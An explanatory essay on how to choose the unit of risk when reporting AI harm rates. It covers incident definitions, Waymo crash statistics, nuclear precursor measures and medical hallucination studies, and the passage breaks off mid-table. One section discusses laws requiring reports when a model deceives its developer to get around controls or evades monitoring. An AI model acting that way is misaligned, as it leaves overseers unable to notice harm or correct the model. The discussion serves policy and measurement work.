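# Choosing the Unit of Risk When Reporting AI Harm Rates

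## What goes into a harm rate

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the amount of use that could have produced them, such as injuries per million miles for a driverless car or unsafe replies per thousand conversations for a chatbot. Developers, regulators and insurers all have reasons to want these rates. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) list evaluating safety measures and estimating insurance risks among the uses of incident records, and both depend on knowing how often use leads to harm.

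Every harm rate has four parts. The numerator is the count of harms. The denominator, or exposure, measures the opportunity for harm, in units such as miles, conversations or users. The rate also needs a period of observation and a population, since a figure for one month may not hold for a year, and a figure for all users may not hold for teenagers. The phrase "unit of risk" covers the first two parts, meaning what counts as one harm and which exposure the count is divided by.

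Exposure matters because a bare count of harms tends to rise whenever use rises. Aviation gives a simple case. Deaths in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970 per passenger mile, according to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI that takes aviation as its model. People fly much more than they did in 1970, so the fall in the plain number of deaths is smaller. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and warn that a raw count of AI incidents mixes at least three things: how readily people notice and report harm, how widely they use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. As a rough formula:

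recorded harms = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

Recorded harms can double in a year because use doubled, even if the system is no more dangerous than before, or because newspapers began covering such harms. Dividing by exposure corrects for the growth in use but not for the growth in coverage.

### From failure mode to injury

Harm from an AI system usually comes at the end of a chain, and an observer can count at any link in it. The chain starts with a failure mode, a repeatable way the system goes wrong. A failure mode produces precursor events, which could lead to an injury whether or not they do. Some precursor events end in an injury, a completed physical, psychological or financial loss to a person.

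In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. That blind spot is the failure mode, and each time it causes the car to drive through a red light, that is a precursor event. If the car then hits a pedestrian, the result is a "harm event". If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss, a term Hoffmann and Frase reserve for cases in which only luck or some unusual intervention prevented the harm. If the junction is empty, it is a "harm issue", because nobody was in danger that time but somebody plausibly could be later. The software does the same thing in all three cases. If one car did all three in an afternoon, an observer could truthfully report one failure mode, three precursor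 events or one injury.

The last link is easy to see with a car, but harder to see when the harm is psychological or reputational. Hoffmann and Frase count any physical injury as tangible harm, even scraped skin, and their annotators mostly agreed on such cases. The annotators disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some readers would call this an inconvenience, and others a source of real distress to the referee or the fans. When Hoffmann and Frase adapted their framework to the AI Incident Database, they stopped separating actual from potential intangible harm because the line was too unclear and the source reports often had too little detail. Many of the harms that people attribute to chatbots are intangible, so counting them requires more judgment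 than counting physical injuries.

### Incidents, hazards, issues and near misses

Organisations that record AI harm use different names for the links in this chain. The two most important definitions come from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the AI Incident Database.

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health, including mental health, or to the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and the paper explicitly classes near misses as hazards. Under these definitions, an event that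 causes no harm is not an incident.

The AI Incident Database counts alleged near harms as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. It defines an "issue" as an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". An AI Incident Database post on the distinction gives the example of researchers who showed that small alterations to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system. The vulnerability was real, but nobody had yet exploited it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) bases its two-tier approach partly on computer security, which treats a known software flaw separately from the actual exposure of someone's data.

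A pedestrian leaping clear of the car is therefore an incident in one scheme and a hazard in the other. However, Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. It is a near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

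Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor in 2026, so adding hazards to incidents would raise the reported figure by 58%. That overstates the effect of near misses alone, since hazards also include general risks and warnings. The division between incidents and hazards is also approximate. Language models label each event from press coverage, and according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event takes the most common label among its articles, so an apparent incident with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them read like hazards.

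The AI Incident Database uses a wider definition of an incident but held only 1,460 of them at the same time. The likeliest reason is that a count depends on how incidents are collected as well as how they are defined. Contributors submit reports to the database and human editors review them, while the OECD's supplier processes over 150,000 news articles a day. The OECD monitor also tends to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, which raises its total.

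Laws and other registers also differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Union's AI Act, like the OECD, ties its "serious incident" to harm that has already happened. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or other realised harm. The exception is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In aviation, as McGregor and colleagues point out, events with injury, death or sufficient damage are called "accidents", and "incident" is the name of the lower tier. Wei and Heim, who count near misses as incidents, observed in July 2025 that no consensus definition for AI had emerged.

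### A question with four blanks

A figure for "AI incidents" means little until its author spells out what went into it. Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard question for this, called SORT for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe: "Among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [time]?" The subjects are whoever or whatever is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, the risk event is the countable harm, and the timeframe is the period of observation. They modeled it on PICO, a template from evidence-based medicine in which a doctor names the patient or problem, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome before looking for evidence.

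The subjects can be people, conversations, pieces of content, systems or deployments. The same harm can raise several valid questions, depending on what the analyst needs to know. The analyst still has to choose one, and stating the rate in this form shows which one they chose.

Small changes in a question's wording can change a count substantially. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a question whose subjects are teenagers and whose risk event is a completed suicide that a language model assisted. A search of an incident database would return few full matches and many partial ones, including adults who died in similar circumstances (the wrong subject) and teenagers who survived an attempt (the wrong risk event). They think a large share of partial matches suggests that the question may be too narrow. They also apply this form of question to real data about chatbots and self-harm.

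### One month of an invented chatbot

This invented example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. In one month a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations with 200,000 users. It gives 5,000 unsafe replies, which occur in 2,000 conversations and reach 800 users. Engineers trace all 5,000 to 3 failure modes. Four people are injured as a result of the replies.

| Question about the month | Calculation | Answer |
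|---|---|---|
| Among conversations, how many contain an unsafe reply? | 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.2% of conversations |
| Among users, how many receive an unsafe reply? | 800 ÷ 200,000 | 0.4% of users |
| How many injuries are there for each conversation? | 4 ÷ 1,000,000 | 4 per million conversations |
| Among users, how many suffer an injury? | 4 ÷ 200,000 | 20 per million users |
| How many failure modes lie behind the unsafe replies? | a plain count | 3 failure modes |

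All five answers are correct for the same month, so a company that wanted to reassure people could publish "4 per million" while a critic published "0.4% of users".

The figures differ because users can have several conversations, and unsafe replies cluster within certain users and conversations. The average user has 5 conversations in the month (1,000,000 ÷ 200,000), so 4 injuries per million conversations become 20 per million users, five times as many. The rate for unsafe replies only doubles, from 0.2% of conversations to 0.4% of users, because the 800 affected users average 2.5 unsafe conversations each (2,000 ÷ 800), and 0.2% × 5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4%. If each of the 2,000 unsafe conversations had involved a different person, 1% of users would have been affected. There are also 5 unsafe replies per thousand conversations, which a reader could mistake for 0.5% of conversations being unsafe. The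 true share is 0.2%, because an unsafe conversation contains 2.5 unsafe replies on average.

The choice of period changes some of these rates but not others. Suppose the same 200,000 people use the chatbot in the same way for a year, with four injuries each month. The year's total is 48 injuries in 12,000,000 conversations, which is still 4 per million conversations. But the rate per million users rises from 20 for one month to 240 for the year. A per-user rate needs its period stated next to it, because otherwise the reader cannot tell whether 20 and 240 describe two different chatbots or the same one over different periods.

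The definitions on the previous pages would also classify this month's events differently. Both the OECD and the AI Incident Database would count the four injuries as incidents, assuming somebody reports them and connects them to the chatbot. The OECD could count an unsafe reply that harmed no one as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. For Atherton and McGregor, a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or an ordinary product error. They would count the unsafe reply as a near harm, and so as an incident, only if the user had been about to act on it and something outside the system, such as a relative who stepped in, had prevented the injury.

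People who report harm rates disagree about which of these to count. The three main options are completed injuries (here, the four people), precursor events (the 5,000 replies or the 2,000 conversations that contain them), and failure modes (this chatbot has three). Four disputes underlie the choice: whether precursor counts predict injuries, when to count many harms as one incident, which exposure to divide by, and whether to combine harms of different kinds and severities into one figure or report them separately.

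## The case for counting injuries

Injuries are the most obvious thing to count, because they are what people want an AI system to avoid. Someone deciding whether to ride in a driverless car wants to know how likely it is to hurt people, and cares how often its software misreads traffic lights only because those errors may cause injuries. Halving software errors doesn't make people safer if just as many are injured. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, call a vehicle technology's performance on the road the "gold standard" for assessing its safety, and rely on test results only until the technology has driven enough miles. They all work for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, so they have a stake in the question, but researchers judged airbags and automatic braking by crash records long before driverless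 taxis existed.

Injuries are also harder to redefine than internal errors. A chatbot developer decides which replies count as unsafe, and can narrow the definition from one report to the next without outsiders noticing. A broken arm leaves evidence that a doctor, a police officer and an insurer can check. Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm partly for this reason.

Until June 2025, US federal rules required driverless-car companies to report every crash that damaged property, however slightly. New rules then exempted many crashes with damage under $1,000. In the release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) concluded that its property-damage figures from before and after the change were not comparable, and it stopped comparing them with human drivers' figures. It expected its injury figures to remain comparable because companies still had to report every crash with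 an injury.

Injury counts can still change with the method. In October 2024 Waymo stopped relying on a single severity field in the federal crash reports and began reading the full case material, so that it could include injuries of unknown severity. In a later correction to its data file, Waymo identified eight crashes that counted as injury crashes only under the new method. The change made Waymo's record look slightly worse, and outsiders could follow it because the crash reports and release notes are public.

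### Completed harm in law

Lawmakers have often drawn the line at completed harm. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
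- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's reporting duty covers more than bodily injury. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report most other serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines "serious". Harm to health qualifies if it puts someone in hospital or impairs a bodily function, even temporarily. An infringement of rights qualifies only if it is significant and on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission argues that without this filter, authorities would receive reports that call for no action. However, the first aim it gives for the reporting duty is early warning, and an authority that receives reports only of completed serious harm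 is warned after someone has been harmed. Industry has also broadly criticized many terms in the definition as vague or undefined, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. An event that killed 99 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not have qualified. The final version instead uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, which has a much lower threshold. The earlier threshold may suit a law about catastrophes, but a count based on it could stay at zero for years while the risk grew.

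### Waymo's results at four levels of severity

Driverless taxis have the most detailed injury record of any AI system discussed here. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most. Both rates are based on the number of crashed vehicles rather than the number of crashes.

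| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row counts crashes in which the police recorded that someone died or suffered an "incapacitating" injury. The second row counts crashes in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, reportedly suffered even a minor injury. A crash that causes only a bruise therefore counts as much in the second row as one that kills someone. The airbag rows measure hard impacts instead of injuries. This is useful because a driverless taxi has no driver to injure and sometimes no passengers, so it could have fewer injuries without being driven any better, whereas its airbags deploy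 whether or not anyone is inside.

The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these crashes than expected from the human benchmark, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If such crashes occur at random, a count of 3 is compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the count is about 183 against an expected 1,024, and the same calculation gives a narrower range of roughly 79% to 85%. (Both ranges treat the human benchmark as exact.) Six months earlier, Waymo had reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes, which also implies a count of 3. The figure rose to 95% because the fleet drove about 100 million more miles and the count apparently stayed at 3.

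IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found a smaller reduction for crashes in general than for injury crashes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and cases in which no real crash had occurred, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this test, counting all companies and including cars with a human supervisor. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage, but no other operator published mileage that the researchers could use.

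The same cars on the same roads therefore had 81% fewer crashes if only those with injuries count, or 68% fewer if an injury isn't required. The 81% is close to Waymo's own figure of 82% for crashes with any injury, although the two studies cover different periods.

Waymo made severe outcomes the focus of its public safety page in June 2025. It said that serious injuries, airbag deployments and reported injuries measure safety directly, and that police records in California systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which makes police-reported crash rates there hard to compare with rates elsewhere. Both are good reasons, but the change also moved attention to outcomes on which Waymo probably looks better, if the gap in the IIHS study is a guide. Scanlon and colleagues themselves warn that a growing body of data makes it easier to select flattering results, and they recommend publishing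 the planned outcomes and benchmarks in advance. Waymo removed the police-reported results from the page but kept them in a downloadable file so that others could check them.

### The cost of rarity

The most serious injuries are the hardest to dispute, but they are also the rarest, so it takes a long time to learn their rate. Suppose that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

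e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below about 3/n per mile. Scanlon and colleagues put the American death rate in 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a death to show that its rate is lower. In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, published a figure of 275 million miles, which the same formula gives for the death rate RAND used, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

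Assessing the rates of less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. The table below applies the formula to the national death rate and to Waymo's human benchmarks for injuries.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Waymo drives about 100 million miles in six months, so it could cover 250 million in 15 months. A competitor with a hundredth of that mileage would need 125 years. The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. A clean record of 250 million miles would therefore describe an average of many versions, including some no longer in use.

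Waymo has now passed 250 million miles, and news outlets and federal records show at least two fatal crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light in San Francisco when a multi-car collision happened around it. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes this as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle and says that Waymo was not at fault. Waymo's report to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, lists the car's speed as 0 mph. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another driver then ran over the rider and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

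With two events instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3. If each crash counts as one death, Waymo's observed rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, below the national average. But the upper bound is 6.3 ÷ 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, almost twice the national average. The record is too short to rule out a higher death rate than that of human drivers. The upper bound would fall to 1.20 if Waymo reached about 525 million miles in total without a third death. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test of fatalities, and it publishes no separate rate for them.

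Leaving out both crashes on the ground that Waymo caused neither would make the comparison with the national rate unfair, because that rate includes every death, whoever caused it. Excluding them would lower the upper bound to 1.1, just below the national rate. Scanlon and colleagues object more generally to judging a local taxi fleet by national averages, because those averages include many roads and conditions the fleet never encounters.

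### Deciding whether the AI caused the injury

To count injuries from an AI system, someone has to decide which injuries to attribute to it. This is difficult for less serious injuries as well as for the two fatal crashes.

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72, another road user ran into the Waymo. Fault was mixed or unclear in 4, and in the other 2 nothing touched the Waymo.

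One of those two began when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, the driver of an SUV tried to get around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this because it covers only surface-street crashes in which something touches a Waymo. It requires contact because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that nothing touched.

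In a July 2026 crash in Los Angeles, by contrast, a car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo's method classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence, so this one should enter its serious-injury count if the police classify the injury as incapacitating. The method can therefore include an injury that happened before the Waymo was involved and exclude one that a Waymo error helped to cause.

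Waymo's defence is that the comparison ignores fault for both its cars and human drivers. Other people also run into human drivers at red lights, and the benchmark includes those crashes. If blameless crashes are about equally common for Waymos and human drivers, they bring the two rates closer together and make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, which depend on who was liable. The study, done with the insurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles, a larger reduction than the 82% for all injury crashes. This supports Waymo's reading but does not prove it, because the two figures come from different periods and records.

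This defence works only with a suitable comparison group, and chatbots have no obvious equivalent of the human drivers in the same city. Some of the invented chatbot's 200,000 users would have been harmed that month without it, and an analyst would need to know how many. The four injuries in the example were assumed to result from its replies. In a real case, somebody would have to establish the cause of each person's injury individually.

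The European Commission proposes a test for individual cases. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The effect can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The test would probably exclude the death in the Tempe crash, because although the motorcyclist might have lived if the Waymo had not been there, nothing suggests that the car malfunctioned. Hoffmann and Frase likewise require a direct link to the behaviour of the AI, and do not count a harm merely because an AI was part of the system that caused it.

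Article 73 requires a provider to report once a causal link is reasonably likely or, for a death, as soon as it suspects one. Authorities therefore learn of deaths quickly, but the resulting list mixes injuries whose cause is confirmed with injuries whose cause is only suspected. Anyone who calculates a rate from that list has to decide how to treat the suspected cases.

### Injuries that nobody reports

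Injuries reach official records more reliably than minor damage does. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, compared with 60% of crashes that only damage property. This favours counting injuries, but the missing 32% can still change the results. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the missing crashes. If it divides the recorded rate by 0.68, its 82% reduction would be about 74% without the correction. Waymo acknowledges that the estimate is national and that under-reporting may differ between cities. It does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

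IIHS addressed the same problem by adjusting the driverless figures instead of the human ones. It removed driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. For example, if somebody complained of pain but left the scene, IIHS assumed the police would not have heard about the crash. Reassuringly, the two methods gave similar reductions for injury crashes, 82% and 81%.

Under-reporting also weakens the zero-event calculation, which assumes that every injury is recorded. If only a share d of injuries is recorded, the upper bound on the injury rate over n conversations becomes 3 ÷ (d × n). For a chatbot with no recorded injuries in a million conversations, the bound is 3 per million if every injury is recorded, but 30 per million if only one in ten is. A company that does not know d cannot calculate this bound.

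Driverless-car companies have sensors at the scene of every collision, but a chatbot company usually sees only the conversation, not what the user does next. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when an AI system's effects are spread thinly over many people, its provider may have no way to detect them and depends entirely on reports from those affected. Some of those people do not know they have anything to report. One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that discards highly qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity. The applicants see only a rejection and may never learn that software screened their CVs.

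Defenders of injury counts can answer that this is a reason to look harder for injuries rather than count something else. Traffic researchers estimated the missing crashes from insurance data and a national telephone survey, and researchers could survey chatbot users similarly. A survey would probably find people who know that a chatbot harmed them, but it would miss the rejected applicants. Finding their losses would require auditing the system's decisions.

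### Harm that nobody can observe

With psychological harm, people who agree about what happened may still disagree about whether it harmed anyone, which removes much of the advantage that injury counts have over internal error counts.

One reply is to count only consequences that others can verify. Under the European Commission's draft, a psychological disease is serious harm when it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. Hoffmann and Frase note that psychological harm can lead to medical treatment, and so to a financial loss that is easy to document. Rules like these allow two people to reach the same count, but the count then depends on who seeks treatment and who can get it. They also leave out distress that falls short of illness, so a chatbot that made thousands of users anxious, but none of them ill, would have a serious-injury rate of zero.

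## The case for counting precursor events

When injuries are rare, unreported or hard to define, a developer can count the events that could have led to them. These events are usually far more common, so changes in their rate are easier to detect. In the invented chatbot's month, 4 people suffered injuries but 2,000 conversations contained an unsafe reply. Suppose the developer changes the software and injuries fall to 2 the next month. If the change did nothing and injuries still occur at random, averaging 4 a month, there is a 24% chance of seeing 2 or fewer, so the developer can't tell whether the change worked. A fall from 2,000 unsafe conversations to 1,000 would leave little doubt that unsafe replies had become rarer.

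Hospitals show a similar imbalance. Wei and Heim cite a study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. Counting only major harm would discard over 99% of the reports.

Developers can also use precursors to find and fix a fault before anyone is hurt. Precursors depend less on luck than injuries do, since a car can run a red light whether or not a pedestrian is in the way. A count of red lights run by Waymos would also describe only how the cars drive, because it would leave out the many crashes in which someone else ran into the Waymo.

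Chatbot developers have another reason to count precursors. They hold the conversations, so they don't need an injured user to come forward. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies run automated classifiers on what users type and what models reply, then analyse flagged exchanges more slowly. OpenAI also uses conversations rather than medical records to estimate how many users show signs of distress. Automated monitoring still misses a lot. In one study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

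Where no such log exists, the count depends on voluntary reports. A US aviation scheme has collected over 2 million confidential safety reports since 1975. Wei and Heim say this is partly because NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the scheme, and because rules mostly stop the regulator from using the reports to punish anyone. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of 800 companies. A rise in voluntary reports of near misses can therefore mean more danger or more willingness to report it.

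All these advantages matter only if fewer precursors mean fewer injuries, which is a separate and disputed question.

### Core damage as a stand-in for deaths

Nuclear regulators have used precursors in place of deaths for decades. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does it. The NRC's underlying goals are about deaths, but counting deaths couldn't show whether a plant meets them. One goal is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes among people living nearby. If 2,000 people in the area die of cancer in a typical year, the goal allows 2 more, but the total varies by about 45 from year to year by chance alone.

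The NRC therefore looks at earlier events in the chain that leads to a death. The chain starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of electric power. If the safety systems then fail, the reactor core overheats and its fuel is severely damaged. If the containment building also fails, radioactive material escapes and may kill people. The NRC (1987) followed this chain for five American plants, from the frequency of core damage to the consequences offsite.

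| Link in the chain | What happens | Numerical goal |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | Water no longer covers the core, which heats up until severe fuel damage is likely | At most 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| Large early release | Radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby | At most 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Death | A person nearby dies promptly or from cancer | At most 0.1% of the comparable risk from other causes |

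Core damage frequency stands in for cancer deaths, and large early release frequency for prompt deaths. According to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, the NRC set the limits on both measures with some margin. What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* explains that a designer can show approximate compliance with the goals for limiting deaths by calculating the frequency of core damage or release, which is easier than modelling the deaths themselves.

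Core damage is itself too rare to count. By the zero-event formula, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 300 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. Analysts calculate the frequency instead:

core damage frequency = sum over initiating events of (frequency of the event × probability that it leads to core damage)

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, and the backup systems then fail badly enough to damage the core 1 time in 1,000. This route contributes 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 per year, half of the allowance. Failures of pumps and other components are common enough to count, so analysts use records of these failures to estimate the probabilities in the formula.

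A stand-in can miss any harm that arrives by a route the analysts did not include. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics complained that the models had not predicted it and that the calculated frequencies were much lower than a simple count of the world's major accidents implied. Siu and colleagues wrote partly to answer these critics, and the NRC commissioner who started the project thought the comparison with world accidents oversimplified. But Siu and colleagues also describe how analysts added detailed fire models only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Analysts began to include reactors at low power or shut down after a French study found that these could contribute as much risk as reactors at full power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected that risk assessments considered only damage to the core, although used fuel in storage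 pools is also a serious hazard.

The NRC has kept core damage in a subordinate role. Its staff discussed a proposal from the agency's advisory committee to make core damage frequency a fundamental safety goal (NRC, 1998). In 2000 the commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to make preventing severe core damage a goal in its own right, according to a later NRC paper.

### Deception that counts before an injury

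California's SB 53 applies similar reasoning to one kind of event, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The developer may have to report this even if nobody is hurt. But Sidhu and colleagues explain that it has to report loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), only if death or bodily injury results. The developer has 15 days to tell the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

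There is a good argument for treating a model's evasion of monitoring differently from other events and reporting it even if no one has been injured. A developer relies on monitoring to notice other problems, so a model that evades it could cause harm before anyone knows that something is wrong.

The deception clause still produces a narrow count. Tests designed to provoke deception are excluded, so a company could see the behaviour repeatedly in them and have nothing to report. Two developers could also observe the same behaviour and reasonably disagree about whether it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. And the law requires reports of individual incidents rather than a rate, so a developer whose model is used ten times as much could report more incidents even if the model is no more deceptive.

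### Wrong sentences and risky advice

Medical researchers have gone further than lawmakers in turning precursors into rates. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 summarised mock consultations between patients and family doctors. The researchers ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They counted a sentence in a note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

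| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (0.65%) | 286 (0.58%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The choice of denominator changes which kind of major error looks more common. Major hallucinations are slightly more common than major omissions per sentence checked, but major omissions are more than three times as common per note. The order changes because omissions are divided by the number of sentences in the transcript, which has almost four times as many as the note. A doctor who signs a note would probably care more about the errors per note. Together, the two kinds come to 0.82 major errors per note, which sounds much worse than 0.6% of sentences.

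The study also shows how quickly precursors can reveal an improvement. Between two versions of a prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 over the same 25 consultations, and no real patient was put at risk. Smaller improvements take more data to detect. Between two other versions, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, but if the versions were equally good, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five. All the study's authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes software of this kind, and they tested only one model.

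*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) counted risky cases instead of wrong sentences. The researchers took 100 real questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists, altered the details to protect patients, and made ten variants of each. For each case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. An AI system could err by recommending a harmful action or by omitting a necessary one.

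In the revised study, with tests from 2026, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases carried a potential for severe harm, depending on the AI system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Without that comparison, a reader might think 24.6% means patients would be safer with no advice.

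Other researchers count whole answers. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues judged 5% to 13% of four models' answers to 222 patient questions unsafe. Among studies of summaries alone, reported hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for such studies. The lowest rate matches the one from Asgari and colleagues. A sentence, a case and an answer give different opportunities for error, so nobody can rank the systems in these studies by their percentages.

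### Deciding what could have caused harm

To count a precursor, an analyst has to judge what would have happened in different circumstances. For example, a chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller to a pharmacist, who ignores it. The same reply would probably never cause an injury if given to that pharmacist again, but it might if given to an ordinary user. Whether it "could have caused harm" depends on which user the analyst imagines, and the analyst can't tell from the conversation alone which one to choose.

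The medical studies deal with this by setting an assumption in advance. Asgari and colleagues assume that nobody corrects the error. Wu and colleagues score the advice as if a doctor would follow it completely, and they warn that their rates are not rates of real clinical events. In their own experiment with 101 physicians, doctors who had an AI assistant often left its good recommendations out of their plans, which shows that a doctor's plan can differ a lot from the AI's. Setting the assumption in advance makes the count repeatable, but the count then measures how dangerous the text is rather than the chance that a patient gets hurt.

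Analysts also need a threshold, because almost anything could cause harm in some circumstances. Suppose we somehow knew the chance of injury in each of the invented chatbot's 2,000 unsafe conversations:

| Chance of injury in each conversation | Conversations | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
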